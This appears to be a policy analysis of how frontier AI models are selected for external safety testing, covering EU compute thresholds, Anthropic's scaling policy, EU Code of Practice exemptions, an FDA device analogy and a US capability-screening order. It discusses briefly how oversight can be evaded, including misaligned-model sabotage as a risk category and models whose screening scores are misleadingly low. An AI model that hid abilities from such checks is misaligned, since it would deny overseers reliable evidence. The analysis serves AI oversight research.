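The opposite error is also common. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that it could not rule out. The count stops at mid-2025, so the number is now higher. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months.

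Epoch treats a model as near the largest training run if it used more than a tenth of that run's compute. Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical compute estimate. The largest is Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and only six of the 25, including Grok-3, used more than a tenth of that. One of the six is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in 2023 and had overtaken by 2025. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest models of early 2025, have no numerical estimate.

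Epoch rates only nine of its 33 training compute estimates as high-precision, and it inferred several others from benchmark scores. The estimates inferred from scores cannot be evidence that compute predicts ability, because Epoch used ability to calculate them.

Raising the threshold once would only temporarily limit how many models it covers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It also projected that only 11 models released in 2030 would use at least a tenth of the compute of that year's largest training run.

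A model far from the frontier may still be unsafe, but testers will often have examined similar abilities already, so they are less likely to learn anything new from a full evaluation. A team that can run about a dozen evaluations a year therefore has a strong reason to test other models instead.

### The dispute over 10^25

The AI Act sets no timetable or formula for updating the threshold. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to one. Amendments that summer did not change the threshold.

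Companies want a higher threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for 10^26, ideally before the rules began to apply in August 2025. It argued that the 10^25 threshold covered less capable models than legislators had intended. It also proposed capability tests as an optional alternative to compute. Tests may well be the better measure, but companies that could choose between the two would have an incentive to pick whichever left their model out.

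Erben and colleagues, who developed a method for measuring and updating the EU threshold, also recommended 10^26 with periodic reviews, according to Ansari. Among the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain above that threshold, and Epoch calls its figure for Claude speculative. The higher threshold would remove many old and middling models, but it would probably also have excluded GPT-5.

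Barnett argues instead that the threshold must fall as training becomes more efficient. He is writing about a government ban on training above the threshold, but the point applies equally to testing. A much lower threshold would create far more work, since in May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP.

The two camps disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall partly because they have different aims. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold. The public is also exposed to dangerous abilities in models trained with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

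Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, doubts that any compute threshold would work well. In Ansari's summary, she argues that thresholds ignore improvements made when a model is used, that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that risk does not always rise with compute. Defenders of thresholds such as Heim and Koessler reply that compute is only a first filter and that regulators can revise the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise recommends using compute to identify models for closer scrutiny rather than as the direct basis for high-stakes decisions.

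That reply largely answers the complaint about unnecessary selection but is much less convincing about missed models. A model below the threshold can get the closer examination only through another route, such as the Commission's power to designate it. Revising the threshold could help, but the EU has kept the same number since 2023, and the people calling for change disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Hooker is right that the relationship between compute and ability shifts over the years, but Epoch's results suggest that compute still roughly ranks similar models of the same generation by ability.

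### Fixed, rising and inference-based thresholds

A fixed compute threshold is easy to plan for, but it misclassifies more models over time. Ordinary models start to exceed it as training budgets grow, and better methods let developers build capable models without reaching it.

A threshold that rises with the frontier, such as one set at a tenth of the largest training run, soon stops covering abilities it once covered. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the threshold rises 15-fold a year relative to that requirement, and a developer could match today's largest model from below the threshold after about ten months. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, it would take seven months. With a fixed threshold starting at the same level, it would take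 2.1 years and one year respectively.

A rising threshold also depends heavily on a single company's spending. Grok-3's training run would have set it at 4.6×10^25 FLOP in February 2025. That would have excluded Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, if Epoch's best estimate of 3.4×10^25 FLOP is right. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. They could announce a new threshold once a year so that companies could plan, but its accuracy would still depend on what regulators knew about that run.

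Adjusting a compute threshold for efficiency gains is difficult because the rate of those gains is so uncertain. Under Ho's range of 2× to 50× a year, regulators might need to divide the original threshold by anywhere from 8 to 125,000 after three years, and no regulator could defend an exact figure within that range. Periodically reviewing the threshold, using evidence about what models just below it can do, would be more credible than adjusting it by an automatic formula.

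Counting inference compute would address a real gap, but it is hard to decide what to count. A total over the model's lifetime would mostly measure its popularity, and nobody would know it until long after release. The compute used for each task is more closely related to ability, but it varies from user to user, and a developer can raise the limit after release. Converting it into equivalent training compute would also require a reliable conversion rate. The estimate that it takes ten to a hundred times more inference compute to match a tenfold increase in training compute is too imprecise for a legal threshold.

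Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of models and found that the technology underlying 15 of them is already in commercial use. These methods could help authorities notice heavy or suspicious use, but most apply once a model is running and would not help choose which models to test before release. Evaluators can account for inference compute more easily during the test. If they give a model as much computation as a well-funded attacker could afford, the result will reflect abilities that training compute does not capture. This helps only with models that another trigger has already selected.

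## When does being more capable than an earlier model trigger testing?

A comparative trigger requires new testing only if a new model differs enough from an earlier one, called the reference model. It goes out of date more slowly than a fixed compute threshold because the reference model advances as the developer's models improve. But someone has to choose the reference model, measure the difference and judge whether it matters.

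Anthropic's safety policy and the EU's Code of Practice both rely on comparing new models with earlier ones. Under Anthropic's policy, a large enough gain in capability at first led to a comprehensive internal assessment and now leads to a published risk analysis, neither of which is an external test. Under the Code, outside evaluation is the default, but a company can skip it by showing that its new model is about as safe as an earlier one.

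### Four times the effective compute

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. From October 2024 to February 2026, it required staff to begin by checking whether a model was "notably more capable than the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". A model below that standard needed no further testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version with this rule, set two conditions, either of which was enough:

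- The model did notably better on automated tests of abilities linked to the main risks, meaning a gain of "4x or more in Effective Compute".
- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

Effective compute expresses a gain in ability as the extra training compute that would have produced it. A developer can estimate it by measuring how scores rise as it trains larger models with the old method, then calculating how much compute that method would have needed to match the new model. Suppose the last assessed model took 10^25 FLOP. A new model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, using methods twice as efficient, performs like a model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP using the old method, so it meets the standard. A model trained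 with 10^25 FLOP and methods four times as efficient also meets it, even though its raw compute has not risen.

At recent rates of progress, a frontier developer's effective compute would grow 4× two or three times a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 4× in about six months. If the compute needed falls tenfold instead, effective compute grows 50-fold a year, or 4× in about four months.

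Anthropic defined effective compute for pre-trained models, so the measure left out gains from later training and better prompting. The six-month condition covered those gains using calendar time, because the company had no precise way to measure them. Anthropic called effective compute an open research question and reserved the right to replace the measure.

The interval was originally three months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its change log that this pace pushed teams to evaluate often at the expense of thoroughness and better methods. Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round three days late and that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. External testers face the same trade-off between frequency and quality.

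In a comprehensive assessment, staff had to identify the most likely and serious ways the model could cause harm, test whether it had the necessary skills, try hard to elicit them, and forecast how far scores might rise before the next round. Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Anthropic used outside evaluators' findings "when available", so a model could be notably more capable than its predecessor without any outsider testing it.

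A fixed factor of four also doesn't account for how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability. A fourfold gain may be harmless in a model far below that level, while a much smaller gain could push a borderline model over it. Anthropic partly allowed for this. If a model was just below one of its capability thresholds, the officer could limit further training to a smaller step until stronger safeguards were ready. A rule for external testing could also use smaller steps near a threshold, but this would require a reasonably good estimate of how close the model was.

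### "Significantly more capable"

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the number. On 2 December, it still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current.

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Those risks are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic compares risk rather than capability. It has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose misalignment or research-automation risks that significantly exceed those it has already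 analysed.

The policy does not define "significantly". Anthropic was using another phrase shortly before the rewrite, having promised reports on the risk of sabotage for future frontier models "clearly exceeding" Claude Opus 4.5. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Anthropic explained that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Showing that one model outperforms another is usually easier than showing that either lacks a dangerous ability, which makes comparison attractive when other tests become inconclusive.

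The vague wording does limited harm because Anthropic still publishes its scheduled reports. A release that Anthropic considers only slightly more capable will still appear in a Risk Report, though perhaps months after the public starts using it. The point of comparison also moves forward whenever Anthropic analyses these risks in a system card. A series of small improvements might therefore never trigger a separate analysis, but Anthropic would then already have published something about each of them.

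Anthropic makes all these judgements itself. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, approves each Risk Report. The company must commission an outside review when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests one, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic determined that it had met the research threshold, based on expected future models.

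Outside evaluators may interpret the same evidence differently from the developer. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, using a private version and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public cannot easily check either side's judgement.

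### How large is a notable gain?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows how hard it is to give "notably" a fixed meaning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record in autumn 2026 with 169, and in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. According to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the five-point gain represents roughly four months of progress.

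Whether a gain of that size would have met Anthropic's old standard depends on how fast effective compute grows. With the two growth rates used above, five points convert as follows:

15^(5/14) ≈ 2.6

50^(5/14) ≈ 4.0

The gain falls well short of 4× at the slower rate and just reaches 4× at the faster one. This example is only illustrative, because it compares models from different companies, whereas Anthropic compared its models with its own earlier ones. But a developer comparing two of its own models would face the same uncertainty. It could defensibly advertise a five-point gain as a new record and also describe it as minor in a risk assessment.

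An overall index can also obscure changes in specific dangerous capabilities. A model could gain five points without improving at virology, or gain one point while becoming much better at breaking into networks. Anthropic planned to weight its effective-compute measure towards relevant subjects such as coding and science. A separate comparison for each risk would be even more useful for choosing external tests, because each kind of test needs different specialists.

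### What the EU exemption removes

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies the comparison to each risk separately. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than its reference model with regard to cyber-attacks, the company can assess that risk without outside evaluators, but it may still need them for biological weapons.

The same status also removes an opportunity for outside scrutiny after release. Signatories normally have to give independent evaluators free access to a released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, but not for a risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer. An exempted model could therefore be released and stay on the market without any outsider having more access than an ordinary customer. The company also does not have to publish a summary of its safety report. If the status covers every risk the company has identified, the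 company can skip the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for the most capable models.

A company that uses the exemption must still run internal evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable and send the AI Office a report justifying the exemption. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but the Office may allow up to 15 more business days. The company therefore first decides for itself whether it qualifies, and officials may not see its reasoning until customers are already using the model.

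### A large, a medium and a small model

Suppose a developer has three models, Large, Medium and Small. Outside evaluators have tested Large for its ability to assist cyber-attacks, the developer has found the risk acceptable, and the AI Office has the report. The developer now wants to release Medium and Small without further outside testing for that risk. To do so, it has to meet three conditions for each model.

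The company must not reasonably foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way. Medium probably meets this condition if the company sells it through the same interface as Large and to the same kinds of customer. If the company publishes Small's weights, attackers could remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors them. Small would then probably not meet the condition, however poorly it scored on tests.

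The new model must not outscore the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark by more than a negligible margin of error. The Code lets the company disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. Suppose that Large solves 62% of 200 hacking tasks, Medium 55% and Small 38%. Both smaller models score lower than Large, but the Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and missing information, and does not specify how wide it must be.

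A statistical test is one way to set the margin. With 200 tasks per model, the standard error of the difference between Large and Medium is:

√(0.62×0.38/200 + 0.55×0.45/200) ≈ 0.049

That is 4.9 percentage points. To be 95% confident that Medium is really weaker, the company needs a gap of about 1.645 × 4.9, or 8 points. Small's 24-point gap is large enough, but Medium's seven-point gap is not. With 1,000 tasks, the required gap shrinks to 3.6 points and Medium passes. Comparing the models task by task would usually reduce it further. Because a shorter benchmark requires a wider gap, a company that wants to exempt a model close to its reference has to do more testing of its own.

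The last condition is that the company knows of no other difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. Relevant differences include the model's design, abilities, available tools, safeguards and propensities (what it tends to do). Medium would fail this condition if the company gave it powerful tools that Large lacked, or dropped a filter to save money. But the condition covers only known differences. If nobody has checked whether Medium is more inclined than Large to deceive users, the company knows of no such difference, and a lightweight test of hacking skill is unlikely to reveal one.

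If Medium meets all three conditions, it makes sense to exempt it, because its abilities fall within a range that outsiders have already examined and testers can do more good elsewhere.

### References that no outsider has tested

The example favours the exemption because outsiders had tested Large, which the Code of Practice does not require for a reference model. Any model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference if the company knows enough about it and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The company need not have put the model through the Code's risk assessment.

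This provision matters less each year. The best models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, or about 20 points since July 2025, so a new flagship is very unlikely to score as low as a model from that time. The provision mainly helps smaller, cheaper models that have caught up with the flagships of 2025. These models are no longer at the frontier, but an attacker may still find them useful, and building them takes less compute over time.

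A newer model can also serve as a reference without an external test. The model must have completed the Code's full risk assessment, but a company can do that assessment without outside evaluators if it searched for qualified ones early and failed to appoint any. The company must then allow for the added uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not expressly require companies to account for that uncertainty again when later models rely on this one as a reference, although the required safety margin should reflect it.

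Established developers benefit most from the exemption because, under the Code, companies are assumed to know enough about their own models to use them as references. To use another company's model, a developer would need its weights and all the other information required for a full assessment. A new company will seldom have these, so its first model may need external testing even if it is weaker than rivals' exempt models.

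A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. During that time, the loss alone does not require the company to withdraw the exempted model.

### How small gains add up

The Code does not make clear whether an exempted model can itself become a reference. A newer reference must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". An exempted model has arguably done so, because the exemption is part of that process. But another passage refers to completing "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the process, which suggests that an exempted model has not completed all of it. Both readings are reasonable, and the Code does not expressly forbid a chain of exemptions.

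If chains are allowed, small gains can add up to a large one. Suppose outsiders test a model and its developer then releases an improved version every month. At the yearly trend of 14 points, each version gains about 1.2 points. Suppose also that a gain of at least five points triggers a new external test.

| Monthly release | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the model outsiders tested |
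|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4th | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| 5th | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 12th | 1.2 | 14.0 |

The developer has to arrange another external test at the fifth release if it compares each version with the model that outsiders tested, but it never has to if it compares each version with the one before, even after a full year of progress at the frontier.

The Code offers some protection against this. Companies may disregard only gains that bring no material increase in risk, and they are asked to interpret the Code's terms in light of its purpose. The AI Office could therefore object to a long chain of small gains. But the Code sets no limit on the total gain, and an official reading the twelfth report would have to look back through the previous eleven to work out that total.

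Anthropic's old rule was better here because it compared each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, rather than with the last release. If each release had raised effective compute by 25%, the seventh would have reached 4×. The EU could get the same result by accepting as a reference only a model that outsiders have tested for the risk in question. This would require more testing, but not an impossible amount. With a five-point limit, a developer keeping pace with the trend would need an external test about every four months. Five such developers would need 14 tests a year for each kind of risk, slightly more than the dozen or so that one team can manage.

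### Evidence from medical devices

The United States has used comparison to regulate medical devices since 1976. Under a procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer can sell a new device if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Most devices cleared this way need no clinical trial. As with the EU's reference models, devices already on sale when the system began could serve as predicates, and a device cleared by comparison can itself become a predicate. The riskiest devices usually go through premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

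*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered serious enough to threaten health or life. Manufacturers had obtained 510(k) clearance for 80 of the devices (71%) and premarket approval for 21 (19%). The 510(k) process, which compares a new device with an earlier one, therefore let through many devices that later proved dangerous. This does not establish that cleared devices are more likely to fail, because far more devices go through 510(k) than through premarket approval.

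*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration 510(k) Clearance and Premarket Approval* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) supplied the missing denominator, the number of devices in each group. It followed about 28,000 cleared devices and 310 approved ones from 2008 to 2017. The approved devices had 2.7 times the risk of recall, and 7.3 times the risk of the most serious kind of recall. The two groups differed from the start, because the FDA reserves premarket approval largely for devices such as heart implants, whose failures are especially dangerous. The higher recall risk therefore does not mean that stricter review makes devices less safe.

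A comparison within the 510(k) system is more informative about the choice of reference. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 156 cleared devices that had recalls in the most serious class between 2017 and 2021. About 44% had relied on predicates that also had such recalls. Devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall as those without. A predicate's poor record was thus a strong warning sign, though some of the difference probably reflects the type of device, since a new infusion pump and its predicate share hazards that a thermometer lacks.

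Chains of comparisons can also become long. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the predicates of a hip implant that its manufacturer recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery, and found 95 devices spanning more than five decades. The manufacturer had not tested the implant in a clinical trial before selling it. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, concluded in 2011 that the procedure could not establish that devices were safe and effective, largely because nobody had systematically assessed the original predicates.

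The analogy with AI models has limits. Regulators can study decades of recalls for physical defects that injure patients. AI models have no comparable record, and much of the harm that testers worry about would come from deliberate misuse or from behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. Engineers can also inspect a hip implant's materials and shape, but two AI models with similar benchmark scores may differ in ways that nobody has yet measured.

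Another difference is that the FDA decides whether a device is equivalent before the manufacturer can sell it, while under the Code the company decides and the AI Office reviews its argument later. The Code is stricter in other ways. A signatory must still run its own evaluations of an exempted model, and with minor exceptions the model may not score higher than its reference model, whereas a new medical device can do more than its predicate if it raises no new safety questions. We therefore cannot use the device studies to predict how often the EU exemption will let a dangerous model through. But they give the AI Office good reason to record which model each exemption relies on, and to re-examine every later model in the chain when a reference model is involved in a serious incident.

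## How do capability tests decide which models outsiders examine?

Testers want to know whether a model could help with an attack or do serious harm on its own. Training compute and comparisons with earlier models are indirect evidence of this, while a capability trigger uses a test to measure it. But testing a dangerous ability well takes much of the work of a full evaluation, and testers cannot fully evaluate every model. Most capability triggers therefore start with a largely automated screen, and only models that score above a set threshold get a full evaluation.

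### Setting the line

The line has to be lower than the score that would really cause concern. A model may improve before anyone screens it again, and a quick test rarely brings out everything it can do. Suppose that T is the worrying score, r is how fast scores rise, t is the time between screens and e is the number of points that better elicitation could add. The line, L, should then be no higher than:

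L = T − (r × t) − e

For example, a company might consider a score of 70% on a set of hacking tasks worrying and screen its models every three months. If scores rise five points a month and skilled prompting could add ten points, a model should get a full evaluation once it scores 70 − 15 − 10 = 45%. Monthly screening would raise that threshold to 55%, so some models would no longer need a full evaluation. The estimates of monthly growth and the gain from prompting come from earlier models, so they may be wrong for a new one. The worrying score is even harder to set, because experts disagree about how many practice tasks a model must solve before it would be much use to a real attacker.

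The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls its version of the screen "lighter-touch model evaluations". Signatories choose and justify the trigger points for these tests, such as a change in who has access to the model, how much inference compute it may use, or which tools it has. A company could, for example, screen a model when staff start using it and again before connecting it to a web browser.

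These lighter tests can be fully automated and need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. The company runs them itself, and the Code sets no score at which the company must act. If the results are worrying, the company must examine the model more broadly or deeply, or repeat the full risk assessment. Independent evaluators take part only in the full assessment, and the Code allows exceptions. A high score on a lighter test can lead to an outside test, but only after the company has interpreted the score.

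### The American order

The United States has gone further than the EU in using a measured ability as the trigger. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

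The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which carries out electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models are covered. The director first consults other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The order does not give the decision to the government's AI testing centre, although NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre as industry's primary government contact for testing.

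The order does not require a covered model's developer to do anything. It calls for the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" for early use. The partners are meant to help secure critical infrastructure. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the model is released to those partners, so the public launch may be later still. The order does not specify what officials should do with the model during that time, so they could evaluate it fully or use it mainly to prepare their own defences.

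The government runs the screen itself, so even a model that scores below the threshold has had an external test of one ability. But the developer has to submit the model first. A developer can calculate whether a compute threshold covers its model, but here the benchmark and the threshold are both classified, so it has to ask the government. If it never does, the government may not learn how capable the model is until after release.

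### What the framework reportedly contains

The White House finished the framework by the August deadline and discussed it with companies on 4 August. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the discussion.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) draws on accounts from people briefed on related meetings. The framework reportedly defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. "State of the art" is a comparison with other models, so the definition seems to combine a capability test with a standard that rises as other models improve. A model could then stop meeting the definition because rivals had improved, even though it could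 still hack as well as before.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because a closed model would be easier to control after release than an open model with the same score on the NSA's benchmark, yet only the closed model would be reviewed.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then examine nearly the same version that customers get, which avoids a common weakness of early testing. But by then a company may have been using the model internally for months. During the review, the framework reportedly limits employees' access and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. Those precautions would reduce the danger from internal deployment, but only for the last 30 days before the release to partners.

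The public still has no official text to check these reports against. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covers or who has access to it. He also asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters for external testing because the UK AI Security Institute depends on American companies sharing their models with it.

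Attempts to obtain the framework's text have failed so far. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Gold (2026) reported in October, in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, that two Democratic senators had separately asked how much influence the industry had on the framework.

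### One agency as author and judge

The NSA director sets the threshold and also decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside party with the right expertise can catch errors in either step. A benchmark might contain tasks that are too easy, or testers might fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, and nobody outside a small group of officials would know. The NSA also hacks foreign networks, so it has its own reasons to want early access to models that are good at hacking.

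The government has reasonable grounds for keeping the test itself secret. If it published the tasks, they could end up in training data, and a high score might then reflect memory rather than skill. Realistic hacking tasks may also involve unrepaired flaws, which publication would reveal. Publishing the threshold would let developers work out how far to lower a model's measured score to avoid designation, and would let other governments learn what the NSA considers dangerous.

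These reasons do not apply to most of the framework. The government could publish the length of the review, the rules for storing models, the criteria for trusted partners and the names of the participants without revealing any tasks. Keeping these details secret also harms developers. Stan (2026) complains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have seen the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. A start-up that doesn't know the rules cannot plan a release around them, and a company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly has no published rule to cite.

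The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to check the NSA's work without publishing the benchmark. The Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on classified projects, and they do not depend on AI developers for funding. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, and the centres would not be fully independent, since the NSA belongs to the department that funds them. Still, a second team that could rerun the benchmark would probably catch many technical mistakes that the current arrangement would miss.

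The government's testing centre might have provided some of that independence, but its own position has become less secure. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre's staff were informally reporting to a White House office.

### How voluntary is it?

Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies can hardly refuse. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for official approval before the general launch in July. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that strongly criticizes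 the administration, but OpenAI itself said publicly that it changed its plans because of the request. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the president could not have imposed it without authority from Congress. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden note that the order contains no penalty for not participating, but warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

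Conner's examples are good evidence that the government can get access to the models it wants, but much weaker evidence about the capability threshold, because they all came before the framework existed. Officials already knew which companies had the strongest models and approached them directly. The threshold would help most with models from less prominent developers, but Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out. The NSA may not want a narrow selection. In August one of its senior officials said that the agency wanted access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. If it got that access, the threshold would only decide which models the government studies closely.

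### Company triggers

Large developers use similar screens in their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 uses automated tests to estimate whether a model is near a dangerous level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or improving AI. Each test has an "indicator" score, set in advance, and a model that meets it may have reached the dangerous level.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets an "alert threshold" below each dangerous level. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests, so the gap between the two serves the same purpose as r × t in the formula above. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for one cyber risk in 2025. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

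Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 screens models for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, that Microsoft treats as "leading indicators" of more dangerous skills. This approach can use ordinary public benchmarks, but it may miss a model with one specialised dangerous skill and modest general ability.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* no longer relies on a fixed screen. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. The policy's only mandatory trigger for outside involvement depends on a judgement about automated research.

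| Company | What crossing the line leads to | Must outsiders test the model? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A deeper study, which may include expert attacks on the model or laboratory trials | No. OpenAI uses outside evaluators if it thinks deeper testing is warranted and they are available |
| Google DeepMind | A response plan and, where necessary, further tests | No. It may add outside evaluators if it needs their expertise |
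| Microsoft | A deeper assessment of the dangerous ability | No. It involves outside experts "as appropriate" |
| Anthropic | An outside review of its risk report, if the public version is also heavily redacted | No. The reviewers assess the report |

None of the four policies makes an outside test automatic. The companies often arrange one anyway, but a model's score on a screening test does not alone determine whether they do.

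Anthropic has made the firmest commitment. A model crosses its research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the company sees or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, and AI's own contribution to research is a plausible cause. Doubling is a demanding standard. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by nine, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81, because it contains two years' progress. Because expected progress counts, Anthropic could meet the threshold in November because of progress it expects from future models.

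The redaction condition applies if the public report omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A future report redacted as heavily as the research section that METR reviewed would probably meet both conditions.

Anthropic must then give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version of the report. It asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them. They can publish criticism as long as they reveal no confidential information. But the procedure does not give them access to the model, so they cannot find an ability that Anthropic's own tests missed unless the report contains some sign of it.

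Tying the review to redaction gives Anthropic a reason to publish more, because review isn't mandatory for a full public report. This is sensible if outsiders read the report carefully. Under this rule, however, a model could cross either of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons without triggering the review. Anthropic thinks that, across the industry, third parties should ideally decide which developers have to provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are good enough.

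### When a low score misleads

A high score on a screening test is fairly strong evidence that a model has the ability being tested, because a model can seldom break into a realistic network by luck. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the test did not bring it out. This matters for triage because outside testers never examine a model whose score is misleadingly low.

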